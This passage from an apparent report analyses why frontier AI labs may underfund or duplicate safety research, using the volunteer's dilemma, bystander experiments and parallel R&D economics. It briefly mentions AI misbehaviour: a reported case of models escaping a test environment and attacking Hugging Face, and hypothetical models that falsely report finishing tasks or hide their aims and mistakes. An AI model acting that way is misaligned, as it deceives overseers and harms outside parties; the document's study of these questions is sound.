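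Most of that private return, about 10.1 of the 13.6 percentage points in the formula that Lucking and colleagues use, comes from business the firm takes from rivals. The other 3.5 or so come from the firm's own increase in output. A lab that publishes a safety method gives it to its rivals too, so the method is unlikely to win many customers from them. If the same proportions held for AI labs, a lab would lose most of the usual private return by publishing.

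Studies using other methods also find that innovators keep only part of the value they create. Innovation Growth Lab's *Measuring the Social Returns of R&D Investment* (2026) describes a study of US Department of Energy grants to small businesses. For every patent by a grant recipient, other firms and inventors produced three more. The original innovators kept 25 to 50 percent of the technological value of their work.

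None of these estimates covers AI safety research. Innovation Growth Lab notes that most studies in this field measure outcomes such as wages, firm growth and patents. Safety research mainly prevents accidents, a benefit those measures largely miss. A lab's private return therefore has to be worked out from the ways safety can make it money.

A lab can charge customers for a more reliable model. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that sells access to a language model to several competing firms. The firms might be travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. These errors damage the agencies' reputations, so both the agencies and the provider have reason to pay for extra safety training. The provider's training helps every agency, while an agency's own training helps only that agency.

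In the model, competition generally leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The provider, which is in the position of a frontier lab, may spend too little, because its fees don't fully reflect what its safety work is worth to the agencies. Tsoy limits the analysis to lower-impact errors and excludes catastrophic risks.

A lab probably gains much less from researching catastrophic risks and publishing the results than from fixing errors that its customers notice. Suppose a disaster would cost the world $1 trillion and the responsible lab $10 billion. A lab that cared only about its own losses would count 1 percent of the benefit of preventing it.

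Low private returns do not prove that firms cut their research when others do more. Lucking and colleagues found that from 1995 onwards, firms tended to do more research when their direct competitors did more. They found no sign that firms cut back when others working on similar technologies spent more. But ordinary research is a way of competing, so a firm has to keep up with its rivals, whereas a lab can use a rival's published safety method without having done any safety research of its own.

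### Diekmann's game

In the simplest kind of free-riding, a player does best by contributing nothing, whatever the others do. Some safety problems may be different, because a lab might be willing to fund a solution by itself if it were certain that nobody else would, but still prefer that a rival fund it.

In *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985), the sociologist Andreas Diekmann described this situation as a game. Each of N players decides whether to volunteer, without knowing what the others will do. Volunteering reduces a player's payoff by c. If at least one player volunteers, every player receives a benefit b, which is larger than c. If nobody volunteers, they all receive nothing.

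The game has N equilibria in which exactly one player volunteers. Each is efficient because the whole group benefits while only one player bears the burden of volunteering. But the players have no way to agree on who will volunteer, and each would prefer that someone else did.

If the players are identical and cannot communicate, nothing marks one of them out as the volunteer. Game theorists therefore look for an equilibrium in which all of them volunteer with the same probability, p. It can be found in five steps:

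1. A player who volunteers gets b − c for certain.
2. A player who does not volunteer gets b unless all N − 1 others also hold back. The probability that they all hold back is (1 − p)^(N−1), so this player can expect b × [1 − (1 − p)^(N−1)].
3. If one option paid more, everyone would choose it, so in this equilibrium both must pay the same. Setting the two amounts equal gives (1 − p)^(N−1) = c/b.
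4. Solving for p gives **p = 1 − (c/b)^(1/(N−1))**.
5. The probability that nobody volunteers is (1 − p)^N, which equals **(c/b)^(N/(N−1))**.

Suppose five labs all need the same safety method, which is worth 100 to each of them and costs 25 to develop. Then c/b is 0.25, and each lab volunteers with a probability of 0.29. There is an 18 percent chance that no lab develops the method, a 37 percent chance that exactly one does, and a 46 percent chance that two or more do. (The figures add up to 101 because of rounding.)

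Under the same equilibrium, therefore, every lab sometimes leaves the problem to the others, and more often several labs do the same work. This can happen even if no lab is careless or hostile to safety, because each is choosing sensibly given what it can expect from the others.

A probability can describe how uncertain the other labs are about what one lab will do, even though labs do not choose at random. If each lab thinks there is a 29 percent chance that any given rival is working on the problem, each has as much reason to start as to wait.

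The equilibrium is also wasteful. Each lab's expected gain is 75, the same as if it always volunteered, so on average it gains nothing from the chance that a rival will do the work. If the labs instead drew lots to choose one volunteer, each lab's expected gain would be 95.

The number of labs changes the figures as follows, with c/b still at 0.25:

| Players | Each volunteers | Nobody volunteers | Exactly one | Two or more |
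|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 6% | 38% | 56% |
| 3 | 50% | 13% | 38% | 50% |
| 5 | 29% | 18% | 37% | 46% |
| 10 | 14% | 21% | 36% | 43% |
| 100 | 1.4% | 25% | 35% | 41% |

Each player volunteers less often in a larger group, as expected, but the group as a whole also fails more often, which is more surprising because more people could help. The reason is in the third step. Whatever the group's size, volunteering and waiting are equally good for a player only if there is a 25 percent chance that none of the others will act. In a pair, this is the chance that the one other person holds back, and the player's own 75 percent chance of volunteering cuts the risk of failure to 6 percent. In a group of 100, each player is so unlikely to volunteer that the risk stays close to 25 percent.

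### How people play it

In experiments, people usually volunteer more often than the formula predicts. Diekmann (1993), in *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game*, gave a questionnaire to 328 students at the University of Mannheim and told them that the points they earned would be converted into money. In fact, they had no co-players, and their payment depended on which version of the questionnaire they were randomly assigned. In the basic version, the benefit was worth 100 points and volunteering cost 50. In groups of two, 61 percent volunteered, compared with a predicted 50 percent. In groups of five, 28 percent did, compared with a predicted 16 percent.

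That difference matters in groups about as large as the set of frontier labs. If each of five players volunteers 16 percent of the time, nobody acts in 42 percent of groups. If each volunteers 28 percent of the time, nobody acts in about 19 percent of groups.

Later experiments tested much larger groups. Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, describes a 1995 experiment in which Axel Franzen gave questionnaires to 203 people who had between 1 and 100 co-players. Participants again volunteered more often than predicted, and the rate did not fall steadily as groups grew.

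In *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) found that individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as the theory predicts. But contrary to the theory, larger groups were less likely to end up with no volunteer. The groups had between 2 and 12 members and played for 20 rounds, which gave people time to learn.

Goeree and colleagues explain this result by adding random variation to people's choices. Even a little variation makes a large difference in a big group. If each of 100 people had a 5 percent chance of volunteering for reasons outside the game, the chance that nobody volunteered would be only 0.6 percent.

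Kopányi-Peuker ran a larger test with 648 people in Amsterdam and Valencia, who each played once. The benefit was €10, and volunteering cost either €5 or €8. The table compares the share who volunteered with the share the formula predicts:

| Group size | Cost €5, predicted | Cost €5, observed | Cost €8, predicted | Cost €8, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29% | 31% | 11% | 20% |
| 15 | 5% | 20% | 2% | 11% |
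| 39 | 2% | 23% | 0.6% | 23% |
| About 100 | 0.7% | 21% | 0.2% | 18% |

Every group of 15 or more had at least one volunteer. In the largest group with the lower cost, about 22 people each paid €5 for a benefit that one payment would have secured. The evidence on the largest groups is limited because there was only one group of 39 and one of about 100 at each cost.

The groups of three did much worse. A third of them had no volunteer when the cost was €5, and 59 percent had none when it was €8. These small groups are a better guide to frontier labs than a group of 100, so the success of the large groups gives little reassurance. Students with a background in economics also volunteered significantly less often than other students, which is another reason for caution about companies that carefully calculate costs and benefits.

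### Volunteering at work

Volunteers in laboratory games usually give up money. Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2025) studied the volunteer's dilemma with real work in *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size*. They hired more than 2,000 people through an online labour market to rate user comments, including for hate speech. After finishing a first batch, workers could volunteer to rate another 30 comments. If at least one member of a team volunteered, everyone in the team received a bonus of €0.90.

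Teams had 3, 30 or 300 members. Between 51 and 55 percent of people volunteered at each size, and the differences were not significant. In a team of 300, that means more than 150 people were willing to do a job that needed only one. The researchers found the same pattern in a second experiment with 2,733 people.

The workers still responded to incentives. Among people who could earn the bonus only by doing the extra work themselves, 68 percent volunteered, compared with 53 percent in the teams. Without a bonus, 27 percent did. So people volunteered less when somebody else might do the work, but it made no difference whether there were 2 such people or 299.

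One possible explanation is that the workers knew the researchers needed the ratings for studies of hate speech. In a further experiment with 338 people, Hillenbrand and colleagues told some workers that nobody would use the extra ratings. Among these workers, 72 percent volunteered in teams of 3, compared with 55 percent in teams of 30. When the work had a purpose, the difference was smaller and not statistically significant.

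Workers were also more likely to volunteer if they expected a teammate to do so, by 5 percentage points for each additional 10 points of confidence that somebody else would. The theory predicts the opposite, because a person who expects others to volunteer has less reason to do it themselves. The workers may have wanted to do what they saw as normal. But the experiment did not control what they believed, and people who are willing to help may expect others to be willing too.

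If labs behaved like these workers, a rival's safety research would encourage them to do more of their own. Individual researchers might plausibly respond this way, because they care about the purpose of their work and what their colleagues think. It is less clear that a company would increase its safety budget, which competes with spending on products.

### People who want to be the volunteer

Some people would rather do a good deed themselves than let someone else do it. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, designed an experiment to find out how common such people are. In groups of two to eight, everyone except one unlucky member received $10. Any of the others could volunteer to give up $1 or $4 so that the unlucky member was paid too. The volunteer and the unlucky member then ended up with the same amount, which was $9 each if the volunteer gave up $1 and $6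 each if the volunteer gave up $4.

Players had 30 seconds to volunteer, and only the first to do so paid. Someone who only wanted the unlucky member to get the money would do best to wait until the last moment, in case another player stepped in. Bergstrom and colleagues therefore counted players who volunteered at the first possible moment as wanting to be the one to help. These made up 15 percent of players when helping cost $4 and was anonymous, and 36 percent when it cost $1 and the experimenters publicly named the helper.

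This helps explain why large volunteer projects such as Wikipedia succeed. A crowd will almost always include somebody who is eager to act, but a group of five may not. If 15 percent of people are eager, there is a 44 percent chance that none of the five is. Even if 36 percent are eager, the chance is still 11 percent.

Recognition may work for labs too, since a lab that makes an important safety discovery gains prestige and may recruit more easily. But people gave less when helping cost more, even when they received public credit. The share who were eager to help fell from 36 to 19 percent when the cost rose from $1 to $4.

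### Sharing the cost

In Diekmann's original game, every volunteer pays the full cost, even if one would have been enough. Weesie and Franzen's *Cost Sharing in a Volunteer's Dilemma* (1998) studies a version in which the volunteers split a single cost. Two labs that split a research programme would each pay half, but if they unknowingly did the same research, each would pay for all of it.

Cost sharing makes volunteering less risky, because a volunteer pays less whenever somebody else also steps forward. For the five labs with a benefit of 100 and a cost of 25, the equilibrium changes as follows:

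| | Full cost for each volunteer | Shared cost |
|---|---|---|
| Each lab volunteers | 29% | 42% |
| Nobody volunteers | 18% | 6% |
| Exactly one volunteers | 37% | 23% |
| Two or more volunteer | 46% | 70% |
| Expected gain for each lab | 75 | 89 |

Having two or more volunteers is no longer wasteful, because together they give up only 25. The chance that nobody volunteers still grows with the size of the group.

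Weesie and Franzen tested the theory by mailing a questionnaire to students in Bern. The 465 responses covered groups of two, four and eight, with a benefit of 100 points and a cost of 40 or 80. Cost sharing increased volunteering, as predicted, but the exact rates did not fit the formula well.

The volunteers could also hold a lottery in which one of them bears the whole cost. Each volunteer's average cost would be the same as if they split it, but people who dislike risk should prefer to split it. But to divide the work, competing labs would have to agree on a plan, check each other's contributions and perhaps reveal what they know. Weesie and Franzen note that their model leaves out the problems of coordination and monitoring.

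### When one player can volunteer more cheaply

The game changes if volunteering is easier for one player than for the others. Suppose one of the five labs could develop the method for 20 instead of 25. The obvious solution is for that lab to do the work, and this is one of the game's equilibria.

But in the equilibrium where each lab decides at random whether to volunteer, the lab with the lower cost is, strangely, less likely to do so. It volunteers 16 percent of the time, and each of the others 33 percent. Because it gains more by volunteering, it is willing to wait only if the others are very likely to act. The others, whose costs are higher, are willing to act only if the first lab is fairly unlikely to. Diekmann points out that, by the same reasoning, bystanders who cannot swim would be more likely to jump in after a drowning person than one who can.

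People do not behave as the formula predicts. In one pair in Diekmann's 1993 experiment, one player had a cost of 20 and the other a cost of 80. According to the formula, the player with the lower cost should have volunteered 20 percent of the time and the other player 80 percent. They actually volunteered 84 percent and 7 percent of the time, respectively.

The results were much less clear in groups of five. When one player had a cost of 40 and the other four had a cost of 50, only 30 percent of the lower-cost players volunteered, compared with 56 percent of the others. A small cost advantage may not be enough to single out one player as the volunteer in a larger group that plays only once.

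Repetition seems to help. Przepiorka and Diekmann (2018), in *Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement*, had 252 students play a game in which a thief could steal 50 units from each of two or five victims. Any victim could pay to make the thief return everyone's money. In some groups the price was 25 units for every victim. In the others it was 25 for one victim and 35 for the rest.

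When costs were equal, each victim acted 47 percent of the time in groups of two and 24 percent in groups of five. When costs were unequal, the victims with higher costs almost never acted, while the one with the lower cost acted 88 percent of the time in groups of two and 73 percent in groups of five. Over 15 rounds, victims in larger groups learned to rely on the one with the lower cost, who acted 84 percent of the time in the last five rounds. Groups with unequal costs also recovered the money more often than groups with equal costs.

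Przepiorka and Diekmann describe a field experiment with a similar result. Trained nurses who heard someone fall from a ladder while another person was present were as likely to help as people who were alone. Students were less likely to help when somebody else was there.

These results suggest that people often leave a task to whoever can do it most easily. This supports the prediction that one capable lab might do the research for everyone, but it does not show that the arrangement is fair. The player with the lowest cost ends up with less than everyone else because the others rely on them. In the stealing game this burden was temporary, since the computer randomly reassigned the roles each round, but a lab that could always do the research at the lowest cost would have to fund it every time.

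### How well the game fits the labs

The volunteer's dilemma fits best when the labs face a well-defined problem, one solution would serve all of them, and each is unsure what the others are doing. Finding a test for some kind of deceptive behaviour might be such a problem. The dilemma does not apply to work that each lab has to do on its own models.

Because there are only a few frontier labs, neglect should be less likely than in a large group of rational players. But a group this small cannot count on the surplus of volunteers that protected the largest groups in the experiments, and it could make a noticeable difference if one lab dropped its safety research.

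The labs also differ greatly in resources, so experiments with unequal costs are more relevant to them than experiments with identical players. But participants in the unequal-cost experiments knew one another's costs, and labs can less easily tell which of them would give up the least by doing a piece of safety research. The lab with the most chips may lose the most by taking them away from its products, while a smaller lab might have a team that already understands the problem. If two labs each think the other is better placed to do the research, the differences between them will not help them coordinate.

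Another difference is that labs interact repeatedly and can respond to what the others do. If one lab convincingly announces that it will do the research, the others can rely on it and no lab has reason to change its plans. This outcome is one of the efficient equilibria, and the labs can reach it without a contract.

Labs may also delay when they can respond to one another's choices. Suppose the five labs decide one after another, and each sees what the earlier ones chose. The last lab will volunteer if nobody else has, because a gain of 75 is better than nothing. The other four can foresee this, so they leave the work to the last. The research gets done, but only after the other four have declined to do it.

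People do wait for someone else to volunteer. Kopányi-Peuker describes an experiment by Linda Babcock and colleagues in which groups of three had two minutes for one member to make an investment that would benefit them all. About 84 percent of the groups succeeded, but in about two thirds of those, nobody invested until the last moments. Participants only had to press a button, whereas safety research takes time, so a lab that waits until a dangerous model is nearly ready may be too late to do it.

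Competition changes the game more fundamentally, because a lab that moves researchers and chips to safety bears the usual cost of volunteering and may also lose customers to rivals that do not. If losing customers adds 25 to the cost, the total rises from 25 to 50. Each of the five labs then volunteers only 16 percent of the time, and there is a 42 percent chance that none does. If it adds 80, the total is 105, which is more than the benefit. No lab would then volunteer, even if it were certain that no other lab would, so the game becomes the simplest kind of free-riding.

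Commercial benefits have the opposite effect. If the research also brings each lab 20 in product improvements or reputation, the net cost of volunteering falls to 5, and each lab volunteers 53 percent of the time. The chance that nobody does the work is then 2 percent, and the chance that two or more labs do it is 84 percent. If the commercial benefit exceeded the cost, every lab would do the research for its own gain.

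The game also assumes that a volunteer always succeeds. If each lab's attempt instead has an even chance of working, independently of the others, an attempt is worth only half as much to the lab that makes it. In equilibrium each lab then tries 32 percent of the time, and the problem remains unsolved 42 percent of the time. If all five labs tried, it would remain unsolved only 3 percent of the time. Some attempts that would be redundant if every attempt succeeded are therefore useful in case others fail.

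Some problems may also be too large for any one lab. A single volunteer would then achieve nothing, and the research would be a threshold public good instead.

Safety research consists of many problems with different costs, so the labs could be playing several of these games at once. With the figures above, they would usually have more than one team on a problem whose solution also improved their products, and often none on a problem that put the lab working on it at a commercial disadvantage. Total safety research could therefore look ample while some of the most important problems went unstudied.

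## Diffusion of responsibility

A lab may leave safety research to its rivals without making the calculation in the volunteer's dilemma. Its managers may feel that the work is not specifically their job, since several other companies could do it. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, in which people feel less obliged to act because others could act too.

Three other problems look much like diffusion of responsibility to an outside observer. Suppose five labs all use a training method that may be teaching models to hide their mistakes, and none investigates.

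- *Free-riding.* Each lab knows that somebody should investigate, and waits in the hope that a rival will pay for it.
- *Diffusion of responsibility.* Managers at each lab have heard about the problem, but because four other companies have it too, they feel little obligation to look into it.
- *Pluralistic ignorance.* Each lab is privately worried, but sees its rivals calmly using the method and concludes that nothing is wrong.
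- *The problem of many hands.* The method later causes harm, and so many people and companies had a part in it that nobody can say who is to blame.

These problems call for different remedies. Sharing the cost would help with free-riding but would do little for labs that see no danger. Those labs need to learn that their rivals are worried. The problem of many hands concerns blame for past harm, and can arise even if everyone involved felt fully responsible and worked hard to prevent the harm.

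### The seizure experiment

In 1964 the *New York Times* reported that 38 people had watched the murder of Kitty Genovese from their apartments and that none had called the police. Researchers have since questioned the report, but it led two psychologists to study why witnesses fail to help.

In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968), students at New York University sat alone in small rooms and discussed their personal problems over an intercom. Only one microphone worked at a time, and the other voices were recordings. One recorded speaker mentioned being prone to seizures, and later began to choke and beg for help. The students could not find out what anyone else was doing about it.

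| Other listeners, as the student believed | Number of students | Went for help before the voice cut out | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

All the students who thought they were the only listener eventually went for help. Of those who thought four others were listening, 38 percent had not left the room when the experimenters ended the experiment after six minutes.

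The students who stayed in their rooms were concerned. Many had trembling hands and sweating palms, and asked whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought that these students were still undecided about helping, torn between the guilt of doing nothing and the fear of making fools of themselves. Scores on personality tests, including one for social responsibility, did not predict who would help.

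The students also said that the presence of other listeners had not affected them, although the results show that it had. A lab's managers could be wrong in the same way if they sincerely denied that their rivals' work made them feel less responsible.

A victim cares more about whether somebody helps than about who it is. If five listeners had really been present, and each had independently had a 31 percent chance of going for help before the voice cut out, the chance of at least one going would have been 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84 percent, almost the same as the 85 percent for a lone listener. But the larger group would have been slower. Darley and Latané calculated that a victim with one listener would have had about a 50 percent chance of getting help within 45 seconds, while a victim with five would have had no chance.

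They suggested three reasons why people hold back in groups. Onlookers share the responsibility for helping, they would share any blame for not helping, and each can suppose that somebody else is already dealing with it. The second reason connects diffusion of responsibility with the problem of many hands, because people who expect that nobody can single them out for blame have less to fear from doing nothing. The third is a belief about the facts that a person can often check, and the jurists required people to check when they imposed a duty to investigate.

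### When the danger is obvious

Later experiments confirmed the bystander effect, the finding that people are less likely to help when others are present. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants. On average, the presence of others reduced helping by 0.35 standard deviations, a fairly modest effect.

The effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies, and in some the presence of others did not reduce helping. The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, described an earlier experiment by Fischer's team in which participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. When the man was small and skinny, 50 percent of participants who were alone went to help her, compared with 6 percent of those who had company. When he was large and looked dangerous, 44 percent of those who were alone and 40 percent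 of those who had company went to help.

According to the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, this is probably because danger makes it clear that someone needs help, and because having other people around makes it feel safer to step in.

Researchers have since used security camera footage to study how people behave in real conflicts. *Would I be Helped?* (Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, 2020) examined 219 public disputes and fights in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9 percent of them, for example by making calming gestures, blocking an attacker or consoling a victim. The intervention rate did not differ significantly between the three cities, although people in Cape Town generally feel less safe.

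On average, about 16 bystanders were present and 3.76 intervened, so most still did nothing that the cameras could record. Each additional bystander multiplied by 1.1 the odds that somebody would intervene. At that rate, ten more would multiply the odds by about 2.6.

This is consistent with the seizure experiment. Each person may have been less likely to help in a larger crowd, even though a larger crowd was more likely to include someone who would. Philpot and colleagues did not test how crowd size affected each person's likelihood of helping.

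### Waiting for somebody else to help

People may help less in groups because they feel less responsible, or because they feel just as responsible but hope someone else will help instead. Campos-Mercade (2020), in *The Volunteer's Dilemma explains the Bystander Effect*, designed an experiment to distinguish between these explanations.

Eighty people at the University of Copenhagen took part, 56 as bystanders and 24 as victims. A victim began each round with 20 points and lost one every second until a bystander helped or 20 seconds had passed. Each bystander had 24 points and lost 4 by helping. In the main part of the experiment, bystanders chose in advance how many seconds they would wait before helping if nobody else had. Everybody knew exactly what the victim stood to lose, which ruled out pluralistic ignorance.

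The timing of help shows what people were thinking. Someone who feels no responsibility for the victim has no reason to help at all, but someone who wants the victim to get help and would prefer that another person provide it will wait a while and then step in.

| Bystanders in the group | Chose to help at once | Chose never to help | Average wait chosen | Victims who got help | Average time until help |
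|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.7% | 25.0% | 5.55 seconds | 75.0% | 5.55 seconds |
| 2 | 17.9% | 28.6% | 9.45 seconds | 92.9% | 4.21 seconds |
| 4 | 11.1% | 35.3% | 10.97 seconds | 98.2% | 3.20 seconds |

(The averages count "never" as 20 seconds.)

Most people who would have helped immediately if alone waited when other bystanders could help. Campos-Mercade concluded that they were free-riding on one another and that diffusion of responsibility was not the main cause. It may still have played some part, because the share who would never help rose from 25 to 35 percent.

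Victims were more likely to get help when more bystanders were present, and on average they got it sooner, although the difference in speed was not statistically significant. This contradicts the prediction of a model in which all bystanders are equally altruistic.

This happened because there were two kinds of bystander. About 30 percent were selfish and hardly ever helped, whether or not anyone else could. The rest were altruistic and would pay to help if nobody else did. The chance that every bystander was selfish was 30 percent with one bystander, 9 percent with two and 0.8 percent with four. The shares of victims who got no help were close to this, at 25, 7 and 2 percent. Each altruistic bystander waited longer in a larger group, but the group was much more likely to contain at least one.

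If five labs each had a 30 percent chance of being unwilling to do a piece of safety research, and their decisions were independent, all five would be unwilling only 0.2 percent of the time. But the labs compete for the same customers and investors, so whatever makes one of them cut its safety research may affect them all. If there is a 20 percent chance that competition becomes so intense that no lab will spare the researchers, the work goes undone at least 20 percent of the time, however many labs there are.

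### How far labs resemble bystanders

None of these experiments involved companies, and frontier labs differ from the students in the seizure experiment in ways that should weaken the effect. Labs know who the other labs are, can ask what they are doing, and usually have months to decide. Darley and Latané thought that communication might have counteracted the diffusion of responsibility among witnesses who could not talk to each other. Fischer and colleagues found a weaker effect when bystanders knew each other.

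Danger may not help here as it did in the experiments. An AI catastrophe would be far worse than a street fight, but a dangerous model may be harder to recognise than a violent man. A researcher may see only an odd test result, which could be a serious warning or a fault in the test. This is closer to the ambiguous situations in which people look to others before deciding whether anything is wrong.

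Pluralistic ignorance does not explain any neglect of AI risk as a whole well, because the people who run the labs do not seem calm about it. Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development and warned that AI models might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. The same week, Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said people should believe the staff of Anthropic and OpenAI when they call their models very dangerous.

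Labs could still misread each other about a particular problem. If a lab finds a worrying flaw in a common training method and sees that no rival has published on it, the lab may decide that the flaw is unimportant. Its rivals may have found the same flaw, kept quiet for commercial reasons, and drawn the same conclusion from everyone else's silence. A lab's conduct may also reassure its rivals more than its warnings alarm them. Legum saw no substantive sign that Anthropic was reining in its own development, and a competitor might take that as evidence that the danger was not so urgent.

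The problem of many hands probably affects safety research more than safety practice. If a lab releases a model without testing it properly and the model hurts people, the lab is an obvious target for blame. If a model hurts people because nobody had studied the way it failed, every lab that could have done the research shares the fault, and each can point to the others. A lab that worries mainly about blame therefore has more reason to test its own models than to do research that the whole industry needs.

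### Responsibility inside a lab

Only people can feel responsible, so the experiments may apply better to a lab's staff than to the lab as a whole. Suppose an engineer on a product team notices that a model sometimes falsely reports having finished a task. The engineer may assume that the safety team already knows, while the safety team may assume that the product team would have mentioned anything serious.

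Having experts nearby does not necessarily stop other people from speaking up. In one version of the seizure experiment, five students believed the other listener was a premedical student who had worked in an emergency ward, and all five still went for help. Five people are too few to prove much, and Darley and Latané noted that the students only had to report the seizure, which takes no medical skill. Likewise, any employee can report a strange result, though few could do the research needed to explain it.

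A lab without a separate safety team has a different problem. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, by the blogger thezvi, reports Musk's reply to critics in early 2026, after xAI's safety team had left. He said that such teams have no power and exist to reassure outsiders, and that at xAI "everyone's job is safety". This could describe a company in which every engineer takes safety seriously or, equally, one in which everybody leaves it to everybody else. To find out which, one would ask who at xAI has to investigate when a model behaves dangerously, and what happens to that person if they do not.

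OpenAI has also moved safety-related work out of separate teams. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in February 2026 that the team's seven employees had gone to other parts of the company. That team promoted OpenAI's mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits everyone, so its closure is weak evidence about technical research.

That August, OpenAI denied disbanding a more important team, Preparedness, which assessed catastrophic risks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). The *Financial Times* had reported that OpenAI disbanded the team at the end of July and divided its work among existing teams. A few weeks before the reported change, OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

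Even if the report was right, dividing up the work need not have weakened anyone's sense of responsibility. People who work directly on a model may be better able to fix it than a separate team that can only advise them. Responsibility would probably diffuse if each team were given part of the assessment and nobody had to judge the overall risk.

### Relying on rivals and governments

There is little public evidence from 2025 and 2026 that labs do less safety research because they think a more safety-minded rival is handling it. Musk's remark about believing Anthropic's and OpenAI's staff comes fairly close to such evidence, but he was trusting their judgement that the danger is real, and did not suggest that their research excused xAI from doing its own. The statements and reorganisations at xAI and OpenAI concern who does safety work inside each company.

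The lack of such statements is only weak evidence that labs do not think this way. No company would gain by announcing that it had left a dangerous problem to a competitor, and the students in the seizure experiment did not realise that other listeners had influenced them. Internal records would be more informative, especially if they showed a lab dropping a project soon after a rival announced a similar one. Even that could mean either that the lab was free-riding or that it had sensibly moved its researchers to a problem nobody was studying.

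Government institutes that test AI models could have a similar effect. A lab might check a model less thoroughly because it expects official testers to find any serious problems, while the testers, who have less time and access, assume the lab has already done the basic work. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 Musk proposed that the leading companies hold a call every few weeks to discuss safety and security and review one another's models before release, with government as a last resort.

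Regular calls would let each lab find out what the others were doing, which would remove one of the main conditions of the seizure experiment. But reviewing models together might bring diffusion back. Suppose a lab that knew it was the only reviewer would find a certain flaw 80 percent of the time. If there were four reviewers, each might trust the other three to be thorough and find the flaw only 30 percent of the time. Working independently, all four would miss it 24 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for the single reviewer.

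## Duplicated research

Even if one lab can meet the duty for everyone, a second lab's work on the same problem is wasted only when the first lab is certain to succeed and its result is certain to be right. In the volunteer's dilemma, uncoordinated labs often duplicate work, and every effort after the first counts as waste. That is correct only under the same conditions.

Labs can repeat research in three ways. Suppose they want to detect models that hide their aims:

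- *Unwitting repetition.* Two labs develop the same test because neither knows about the other's work.
- *Parallel approaches.* One lab looks for hidden aims in what a model writes, and another looks in the model's internal calculations, in the hope that at least one method works.
- *Independent checks.* One lab reports that a model has no hidden aims, and another examines the same model to see whether that is true.

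Repeating work unknowingly is usually wasteful, although two labs that reach the same result separately and then compare their work have checked each other by accident. The other two kinds of duplication can be worth funding.

### What a second effort adds

Suppose three labs each try a different approach to a problem, and each approach independently has a 30 percent chance of success. The chance that all three fail is 0.7³, or about 34 percent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 66 percent. If all three labs try the same approach, and it works either for all of them or for none, the chance of at least one success stays at 30 percent, and the second and third labs add nothing to it.

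Even when labs take different approaches, each extra lab adds less to the chance of success than the one before. That chance rises from 30 percent with one lab to 51 percent with two and 66 percent with three.

Similar arithmetic applies to safety tests. If each of two independent tests misses a flaw 20 percent of the time, both miss it 4 percent of the time. Two tests that share a blind spot may do no better than one. Real tests probably fall between these cases. For example, if neither test can detect one flaw in ten, and each independently misses a ninth of the rest, each test still misses 20 percent of flaws, but the two together miss about 11 percent.

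These figures affect when a lab is released from a collective duty. If the other labs could stop once one had started, much as ships may turn back under the SOLAS rule, a problem that the first lab had a 30 percent chance of solving would go unsolved 70 percent of the time.

### Trying several approaches at once

In 1961 the economist Richard Nelson used the development of a fighter aircraft to show that parallel research can even save money. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) describes his example. Building and flying a prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. The design has a 40 percent chance of being good, in which case finishing it costs $50 million and takes another 20 months. Otherwise, finishing costs $100 million and takes another 50 months. An air force that builds several prototypes at once finishes only one, choosing a good design if it has found any.

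Nelson assumed that each month of delay was worth $1 million to the air force. The last column adds that amount to the cost:

| Prototypes | Expected cost | Expected time | Cost including delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90.0m | 58.0 months | $148.0m |
| 2 at once | $88.0m | 50.8 months | $138.8m |
| 3 at once | $90.8m | 46.5 months | $137.3m |
| 4 at once | $96.5m | 43.9 months | $140.4m |
| Up to 3, one after another | $80.4m | 65.7 months | $146.1m |

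Building two prototypes is cheaper and faster than building one, because the air force is then less likely to have to finish a bad design. When delay also matters, three are best. Nelson concluded that "we should be wary in damning the wastefulness of independent and competitive efforts".

The last row comes from Scherer, who objected that Nelson had not considered building one prototype, testing it, and starting another only if the first was bad. This costs less than any of the parallel plans but takes longer, so the choice depends on how much a delay matters. Labs could try one safety method after another if they could hold back their next models for as long as necessary, but they have a much stronger reason to try several at once if they intend to release those models within months.

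In a memo titled *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) found that conditions most favour parallel work when developers want a large technical advance, do not know which approach is best, and can build prototypes cheaply compared with the finished system. Safety research often seems to meet these conditions, since a small experiment costs far less than training a frontier model.

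The atomic bomb project shows how hard it can be to pick the best approach in advance. According to Scherer, the US government initially backed five ways of producing the material for a bomb, each expected to cost about $100 million, and their apparent ranking changed several times between 1940 and 1943. Centrifuges were one of the two favourites in December 1941, but they proved so difficult that the government cancelled the planned plant less than a year later.

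Scherer also found that backing more approaches makes sense when success is worth more and when each approach is less likely to succeed. In one of his examples, each project has a 5 percent chance of success, so it takes 60 projects to reach a 95 percent chance that at least one succeeds. Every frontier lab could work on a safety problem that hard without wasting effort, provided the labs tried different approaches.

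Competition may not produce the right amount of parallel work. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* presents a model in which some duplication is worthwhile because it raises the chance of success, but competing firms may duplicate too much.

### Why researchers crowd into one approach

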